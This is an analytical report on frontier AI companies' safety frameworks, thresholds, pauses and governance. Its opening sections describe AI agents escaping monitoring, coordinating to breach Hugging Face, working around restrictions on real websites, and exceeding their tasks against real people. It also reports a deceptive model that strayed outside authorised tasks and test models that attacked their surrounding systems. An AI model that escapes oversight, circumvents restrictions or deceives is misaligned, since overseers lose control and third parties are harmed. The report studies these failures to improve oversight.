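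METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated with one another over several days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it occurred. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several earlier chances to notice the activity, the first in late May, when an internal team saw some of it.

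OpenAI's monitoring system did not cover the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, because it considered these the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

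Monitoring is expensive, which helps explain the choice. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. A company will therefore want to monitor only the models it considers dangerous, but then a dangerous model that it wrongly judges safe will go unmonitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

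On 9 October, Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and everyday use inside the company. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

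Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specializes in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, ran into the same problem. During a cyber test, it gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

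OpenAI and the institute had both made their tests realistic to get a reliable measurement, and the realism increased the danger. This complicates any framework that relies on measuring dangerous abilities. Tests can themselves cause harm, so the search for risks should include them.

### A missing hazard or a misjudged one

A wider search can find hazards that nobody listed, but it won't help when people listed a hazard and underestimated how large or close it was. In that case, they need better estimates and more caution about the estimates they have.

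The Hugging Face incident belongs mainly with the misjudged hazards. OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks as a risk category and had also named the undermining of safeguards as a danger. Its staff were running the test because they knew a model could break into computer systems. Pachocki's explanation concerns the model's ability, which OpenAI had underestimated.

But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also had a gap in coverage, because it requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The framework listed the right danger but applied most of its safeguards at a later stage. Since nothing was missing from the list of risk domains, an analyst would have found the gap only by asking where and when each danger could arise, including during the company's own tests.

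The coordination between agents may come closer to a hazard that nobody had listed. None of the categories that Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute report from OpenAI's framework is about many agents working together. OpenAI's researchers may have considered the possibility without publishing it. But a team inside the company had seen part of the behaviour by late May, and by then the more urgent failure was that nobody reassessed the risk as a result. SaferAI had identified the same missing link between findings and risk models in all twelve frameworks.

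A company that filters risks by the harm they have done so far may also discard early evidence of a severe one. Anthropic described the harm from its incidents as minimal, so no framework reserved for catastrophes would include them. But the behaviour involved, a model working around a restriction to finish its task, could matter a great deal in a more capable model with access to more important systems.

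The record of incidents tends to underrepresent hazards missing from companies' lists, because incidents come to light where people are looking or where a victim notices something wrong. A break-in at another company leaves records that investigators can study. But no team monitors for a hazard that nobody has thought of, and the harm may look like an ordinary crime or a run of bad luck. These cases therefore don't show that companies mostly have the right lists and only need to estimate the risks better.

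### Risks that arise during development

The 2026 incidents have led several organisations to pay more attention to what happens before release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that rapid progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", especially because risks now emerge "during AI development itself". The institute wants to develop technical practices with the companies and says it is not trying to impose requirements on them. Its view carries some weight because it has tested frontier models for three years, and its own agents had caused an incident two months earlier.

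Others have reached similar conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks also depend on how developers use those models internally. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in regulation. It also says that the harms and the acceptable level of risk still need to be defined. The committee is right to treat these separately, because a company could monitor every internal run closely and still be watching for too few kinds of harm.

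OpenAI has gone furthest on the first of them. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. These changes address the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened, but they do less about the categories themselves. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It described new monitoring, stronger isolation of its test systems and more alignment research, but did not say it would bring back the dedicated search for new risks that it had promised in 2023.

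## How danger thresholds are set, and where they are weak

After a company lists a risk, it has to decide how much of that risk is too much. Most frameworks set a capability threshold, but the company also has to decide how much harm it will accept, how it will measure the capability, and how well the safeguards must work.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

The table separates the four, using the company that is about to release the fraud-capable assistant. Its figures are invented, here and below.

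| Term | What it settles | Fraud example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | How much harm the company will accept, and how likely | At most a 1% chance per year that fraud using the assistant causes losses above $1 billion |
| Capability threshold | Which ability makes the model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards | The assistant can talk strangers into sending money as well as a trained human scammer can |
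| Key risk indicator (KRI) | Which measurement shows whether the model has that ability | The share of volunteers in controlled trials who agree to send play money |
| Key control indicator (KCI) | Which measurement shows whether the safeguard works | The share of fraud campaigns that monitoring stops in time, with a target of 80% |

Mixing these up can hide differences between companies. Two companies could share a capability threshold for fraud but accept very different amounts of harm, because one releases its assistant with strict monitoring and the other with almost none. An indicator can also be a poor measure of what it stands for. Volunteers who know the money is pretend may be easier to persuade than real victims, in which case the trial would overstate the danger.

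### How they should fit together

Stelling and colleagues start from the tolerance and derive everything else from it. For fraud, the company would go through these steps:

1. It sets the tolerance at a 1% yearly chance of losses above $1 billion.
2. It builds a risk model, which breaks the fraud into stages and estimates how often criminals would succeed at each stage with the assistant's help.
3. It uses the risk model to find how persuasive the assistant could become before the risk exceeds the tolerance. Here, that point is a match with trained human scammers.
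4. It works out how many campaigns monitoring would have to stop, at that level of persuasiveness, to bring the risk back within the tolerance. Here, the answer is 80%.
5. It measures both indicators, and holds the assistant back if monitoring falls short.

The residual risk *R* depends on the KRI, *x*, and the KCI, *y*. The company must choose *y* so that *R*(*x*, *y*) is no more than 1%.

Suppose that trained people posing as scammers persuade 12 out of 100 volunteers, and the assistant persuades 13. The assistant has matched them, so the rule applies. The company then stages 200 mock campaigns, and its monitoring stops 140 of them, or 70%, before the mock victims pay. That rate is too low, so the company must delay the release until the monitoring improves. If the assistant had persuaded 11 volunteers, the staff would be arguing about whether it had matched the people. With so few volunteers,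 it probably would have, but the staff should decide what counts as a match before they see the results.

The 80% target still needs justifying, because stopping a fixed percentage of campaigns does not limit the total harm. For example, criminals might run 1,000 campaigns a year without the assistant. If it makes fraud so cheap that they run 5,000, stopping 80% still leaves 1,000, as many as before. If they run 20,000, it leaves 4,000. The right target therefore depends on a forecast of how many attempts there will be, which has to come from the risk model. The company also has to define "in time", because a campaign that monitoring stops after fifty victims have paid should not count as a success.

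Stating the tolerance openly also makes backsliding visible, as Stelling and colleagues point out. If the company later cut its monitoring target from 80% to 60% while the tolerance stayed at 1%, it would have to explain what had changed.

A threshold also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and models improve between tests. Anthropic found this margin hard to quantify. Its first policy set a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed the tests should still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one risk domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how much further scaling would improve a model's abilities. These estimates better reflected the scientific uncertainty, but outsiders lost a number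 they could have checked.

### What the frameworks contain

None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored states its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. Several give only a severity. One of the clearest is xAI's, which covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction and is set at over 100 deaths or damage above $1 billion. Anyone could check a disaster against that figure afterward, but xAI gives no numerical probability, so nobody can tell whether it would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster or only one in a million. xAI also sets no tolerance for losing control of a model.

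The severity of harm that companies use to set thresholds varies widely. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's figure but fall short of OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "catastrophic" refers to harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is higher still. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds there exploratory.

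No company describes a process for choosing its risk tolerance, and almost none mentions seeking outside advice on it. Google DeepMind scores 10% for drawing on research and industry forums when it sets its thresholds. These omissions are serious because most of the people who would be harmed have no say in the company's decisions.

A company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable. Publishing a rough range for the risk it is willing to accept, with its reasoning, would at least let other people dispute that judgement. One reasonable objection is that nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic with much accuracy, so a figure such as 1% might make a guess look precise. A company's lawyers would also probably advise against publishing how large a chance of mass death it was prepared to take.

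Most capability thresholds are also vague. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for numerical KRI thresholds. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift", the help a model gives beyond what people could get elsewhere. If a hypothetical model raised beginners' success rate at a laboratory task from 10% to 15%, one evaluator could call that meaningful and another could call it trivial, and both judgments would fit the framework.

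OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is the best counterexample. It requires "a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check this. But if the company has to watch progress run five times faster for several months before it can be sure, it may have built several dangerous models by then, so the threshold needs an earlier indicator if it is meant to give warning.

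xAI went the other way. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version, of August 2025, left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, the cyber test results of xAI's Grok 4 model exceed the thresholds in the draft.

A model can also become more dangerous while its test scores stay the same. If voice cloning becomes cheaper, or criminals learn better ways of prompting, an assistant that posed an acceptable risk in January may no longer do so by June. Ten of the twelve companies score 10% or less for monitoring such changes. Google DeepMind does better because it considers information beyond its model tests, and Meta acknowledges that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse.

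### Safeguards without targets

Companies describe protection against theft of their models more precisely than protection against misuse. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. These levels rank defences by the kind of attacker they should withstand. G42 specifies that even a state-backed malicious group should be highly unlikely to obtain the model.

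No company scores above 10% on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI comes closest, with three aims stated in words: resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), detecting harmful use through monitoring, and restricting some abilities to vetted users. Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but does not define "moderate". Stelling and colleagues suggest targets such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

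A limit on the percentage of attacks that succeed would need to specify the type of attacker. A filter can stop 99% of clumsy attempts but almost none from a skilled team with a month to work on it, so a company could meet a 1% limit by testing against weak attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly addressed this by requiring that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. This describes the attacker better than a percentage alone would, but doesn't define how unlikely is enough.

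The same problem affects the decision to release. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the leadership. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better than the old one, but objected that it hardly specifies how much assurance the safeguards must provide and so "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair because, although review by a capable group is useful, a group with no set standard can approve any argument it finds persuasive.

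No company shows in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the residual risk within a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scores highest on this, at 50%, because it explains why a stolen model would be dangerous enough to justify each security level.

The promises to stop are hedged as well. Four companies share the top score of 50%:

- OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at the Critical level but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released.
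- Anthropic, in the 2025 version that the study scored, committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used softer language about models already in use.
- Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.
- xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

xAI's version would be almost impossible to break. It could leave a dangerous system running and still have kept its word, since it promised only that it might act.

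### Clauses that measure risk against competitors

Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards because of what its rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had shifted, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

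According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own model "would be small" in such a case. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has a similar effect, because a model cannot uniquely enable something that a rival's model already enables.

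The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected assistant to run scams, withholding a similar one protects few people, and the careful company loses customers, income and influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic adds that it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

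But small additions accumulate. If five companies each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe (an invented figure), each can call its own share small while the total reaches about 2.5%. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that such clauses tie a company's standards to industry practice rather than to the absolute level of risk. If every company has one, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them. The clauses also reward a company for finding that its rivals are careless, although it can see little of their internal safeguards. Every company that considers itself the responsible one can use the argument about losing influence.

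The marginal argument is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who already has one tool for fraud may gain little from a second, but a model that escapes its developers' control can still do harm even if a rival's model has already escaped. A framework that keeps a competitor clause should at least limit it to risks where one model can substitute for another.

### Anthropic's move from fixed thresholds to Risk Reports

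Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". By February 2026 it was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold for automated AI research, which Williams and Freund describe as the ability to do the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which replaced that threshold with a higher one.

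Anthropic's new policy keeps capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic now recommends that any developer at a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. It does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally, and its unconditional promises are more modest, such as keeping its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its earliest ones.

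Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem: if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. It also found detailed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when crossing it means costly safeguards or a pause. The old rule could therefore have made Anthropic's models look safer than they were.

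Anthropic has replaced the fixed rule with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic describes its evidence and safeguards, assesses the absolute risk that remains, and discusses whether it has crossed a threshold. It must then explain why the benefits justify the risks. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on its own contribution being small, it must compare itself with competitors and get the report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors.

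A risk tolerance sets a ceiling, and a model whose risk exceeds it stays off the market however useful the model is. If a company instead weighs risks against benefits, a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk, and the company estimating both expects to earn money from the model. Anthropic's promise to say openly when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms reduces this problem but does not remove it.

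Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), an example of the new approach, divides its case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so a critic can challenge a particular step. One claim is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four separate arguments, none of which it rates more strongly than "unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would not all fail for the same reason. However, a model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine more than one of them, which Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation. The report gives these likelihoods in words, so readers cannot calculate the total risk or compare it with a tolerance.

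Some of the thresholds in version 3.4 are more precise than "meaningful uplift". The one for novel biological and chemical weapons describes a model that could replace scarce specialists. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists worldwide. The weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI helps double the rate of progress, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. If progress normally multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

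Anthropic revised even this definition in April and again in July, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI did much of the research but other sources of progress slowed down enough to keep the overall pace constant, because the trend might simply continue. That fits its aim of detecting runaway self-improvement. But it also means that AI could take over most of the research at the company without triggering the threshold, as long as the total speed did not rise enough.

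### What GovAI's researchers and other critics made of it

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive on closer study. They describe three choices Anthropic would have had if it could not make a model safe enough. It could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third choice, and they value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and giving reasons for going ahead.

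Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown governments that the danger was real. If Anthropic instead publishes a report acknowledging high risk and justifying the release, that would cause much less alarm. They also expect other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of its reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

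Williams and Freund summarise the complaints of other critics, who trust Anthropic's new promises less because, they say, it let people believe the old one was binding. Some also argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. That is an odd defence of the change, since it implies that the promise was never worth much.

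Most usefully, they observe that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. In its current text, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, or "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. The policy therefore now favours looser safeguards when the evidence is unclear, instead of stricter ones as before.

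Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI's Astra was the first test of a company's highest published threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

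A model reaches the Critical level if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a single broad instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it.

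These results are alarming, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether they were enough to meet the threshold. It chose the more cautious answer, so the threshold's vagueness did no harm in this case.

The safeguards are harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still complied with about one jailbreak in twelve, and OpenAI relies on filters, monitoring and account restrictions to catch those. It published no figure for how well all the layers work together, and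 no target they had to reach.

OpenAI's framework contained no target to compare the results with. Stelling and colleagues had noted that it described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. So OpenAI defined the stricter requirements, built the safeguards and judged them adequate in the same few weeks, with a finished model waiting for release. The judgement may well have been right, but a KCI is meant to be set in advance so that the standard is fixed before anyone knows how much work or delay it will involve.

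OpenAI did restrict access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get them at first, with wider access for defenders later. It also reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI based its decision on the safeguards themselves and did not cite competitors' actions.

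OpenAI did set one numerical target that August, which was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity during training or tests. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is close to a proper KCI, since anyone with the logs could check it. But it only measures how fast the system responds to activity it detects, so a system that missed half of all dangerous activity could still meet it.

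The rewritten Preparedness Framework that OpenAI promised in August had not appeared by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the promise, is a separate document about legal requirements, in which OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The April 2025 thresholds are therefore still in force, although OpenAI has said it needs an approach that goes beyond them.

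### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work several times in 2026:

| Announced | What the company held back | Reason | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| August, OpenAI | A large training run for future versions of Astra | Need for more evidence of alignment and working safeguards | New safety and security requirements; the run restarted on 28 August |
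| September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of alignment tests | None announced; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November, Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weaknesses in misuse filters | Better filters |
| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | A delay of at least six weeks, to January |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned release. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the model's October launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. A framework built only on capability thresholds would not have caught this,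 because the problem was the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous new ability. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Anthropic's announcement came on 30 November. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The pause on general releases is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

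Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely even while the promise was in force. The pause is some evidence that a company's intentions matter more than the wording of its framework. But a six-week delay is a much easier test than the old policy could have set. That policy could have required Anthropic to stop until its safeguards were ready, even if competitors overtook it, and no company has yet faced that choice in public.

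Neither of Anthropic's pauses is tied to a measurable standard. One is a delay that ends in January, whether or not security has reached a particular standard by then. The other, a pause on releases, depends on better filters, but Anthropic has not published how much better they must be.

Anthropic has set a checkable goal elsewhere. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, included building an internal system that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But the goal concerns how well Anthropic finds holes in its filters for chemical and biological weapons, while a KCI would have to measure how many holes remain.

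Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would add rules on the speed of research to the existing rules on releasing dangerous models. Speed limits would need the same parts as any other threshold: a measure of how fast is too fast, a level of safeguards that permits more speed, and a reason to think that the two together keep the risk acceptable.

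## Who is responsible for risk decisions, and who checks them

A danger threshold has little effect unless somebody has the authority to enforce it against colleagues who want to release the model. Banks, insurers and many other large organisations divide that responsibility among three groups, in what risk managers call the three lines model. AI companies mostly explain in their frameworks who decides on a release, but they explain much less about who may challenge the decision or who checks afterwards that the company followed its own rules.

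### How the three lines model works

The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as a bank's loan officers. Each risk has an owner among them, who is answerable for keeping it within the bank's tolerance. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise the business and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their job. Auditors report to the board of directors, so the executives they examine cannot easily suppress the findings.

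Each group has its own weakness. Lenders earn more by lending more, so they have a reason to judge borrowers safe. Risk specialists gain less from a loan, but they can lose arguments with the lenders, who bring in the money. Auditors are the most independent, but they usually review decisions only after they are made. Large banks had all three groups before the 2008 financial crisis, so the arrangement doesn't prevent disasters by itself, but it does make it harder for one optimistic person to decide alone.

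The company with the fraud-capable assistant could use the same arrangement. In its invented test, monitoring stopped 70% of mock fraud campaigns, short of the 80% target. Suppose the sales team has already announced a release date. The decision might go like this:

1. The head of the product, who owns the fraud risk, can hold the assistant back without asking anyone. But this is also the person who suffers most from a delay.
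2. The chief risk officer checks the test and the head of product's reasoning. Depending on the company's rules, the officer can either block the release or only object and take the objection higher.
3. A management risk committee hears both sides. It can refuse, or set conditions, such as releasing the assistant without its voice function.
4. The chief executive settles any remaining disagreement. If the chief executive can overrule the committee, the committee's refusal is only advice.
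5. The board's risk committee can reverse the chief executive's decision, provided that somebody tells it in time.
6. Internal auditors cannot stop this release. Some months later, they check whether the 70% result reached the committee and whether anyone quietly lowered the target, and they report what they find to the board.

A framework should therefore make clear whether each person's "no" is binding, who can overrule it, and whether silence counts as consent.

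### What the companies have set up

The table fits four companies' arrangements into the model, using the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Company | Takes or owns the risk | Advises and challenges | Audits | Oversees from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Feedback from staff and outsiders, mostly at the company's discretion | Outside review of procedure, about once a year | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
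| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | No internal audit; outside checks on security | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board | Apparently the same body | Internal compliance audits and annual outside audits | Little or nothing |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with loosely defined duties | The company's general internal audit | Little or nothing |

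Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and ensures that there are enough resources to carry out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. The difference matters because an officer who approves a release would find it hard to review that decision independently.

Anthropic is also the only one of the twelve companies with a clear oversight body outside its board. Under the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, the Long-Term Benefit Trust received each release decision and the supporting reports before Anthropic went ahead, but this did not in itself give the Trust the power to refuse. The newer policy goes further, and the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the chief executive, the board and the Trust among those who can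 veto big advances in capability. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement still depends on trusting the company.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is the best advisory committee on paper, and OpenAI scores 90% for it. But the company's leaders "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", so OpenAI scores only 50% for challenge. The strongest check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand information, reverse a decision or order a different course. But directors who meet a few times a year will mostly depend on executives to tell them which decisions need their attention.

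Despite its name, G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a committee of managers. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product. That probably makes the committee more cautious, but it leaves it less clear who in the business answers for the risk. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so its high marks are less surprising. Microsoft, by contrast, scores 75% for risk ownership, the highest of the twelve, because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives.

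### Clear deciders, few challengers

Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, score 75%. Companies score much lower on having people whose job is to question those decisions. The median score is 0% for each of three roles: an executive risk officer, a management risk committee, and a central risk function (a team that coordinates all of the company's work on AI risk). Nvidia scores highest on the central risk function, at 50%, for teams that have "the authority and expertise to intervene", though it doesn't specify their roles.

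Seven of the twelve companies score 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Their frameworks don't commit them to having internal auditors examine AI risk, although Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, as large listed companies, have auditors who examine their financial controls. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, but leaves it unclear whether its auditors would judge the risks and safeguards or only check that staff followed procedure.

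Outside audits can be just as narrow. Anthropic limited its roughly annual review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a report on a model's dangers and sent it to the right people without checking whether the report was correct.

The peer ceiling for governance is as high as 75% because different companies have adopted different parts of the governance model. A company could copy Microsoft's risk owners, G42's committee and outside audits, Anthropic's risk officer, and OpenAI's advisory group and board committee. It would still have to work out how internal auditors should examine AI risk and how a central team should coordinate the work.

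Employees can also act as a check, because they often see a broken rule long before an auditor does. Anthropic and G42 each score 90% for protecting staff who speak up. At Anthropic, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer can go to the board. The company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option helps employees who have seen only part of a decision and may not be sure enough to make a formal accusation.

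### Why some promises are hard to break

To establish that a company broke a commitment, an outsider has to know who should have acted, what they should have done, and when. Words such as "may" and "as appropriate" can leave all three unspecified. Suppose the company in the fraud example had written "we may delay a release where appropriate". It could release the assistant with monitoring that stopped only 70% of mock campaigns, and even a regulator with every internal email could not prove a breach, since nobody had decided that a delay was appropriate. If the company had written "the risk owner will delay the release if monitoring stops fewer than 80% of mock campaigns", the test result would be enough to prove that the release was a breach.

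Stelling and colleagues found wording throughout the frameworks that leaves companies discretion, often over the checks themselves. G42 seeks expert advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". Meta consults outside experts "where relevant". OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it considers this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available", and OpenAI decides whether both conditions are met. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

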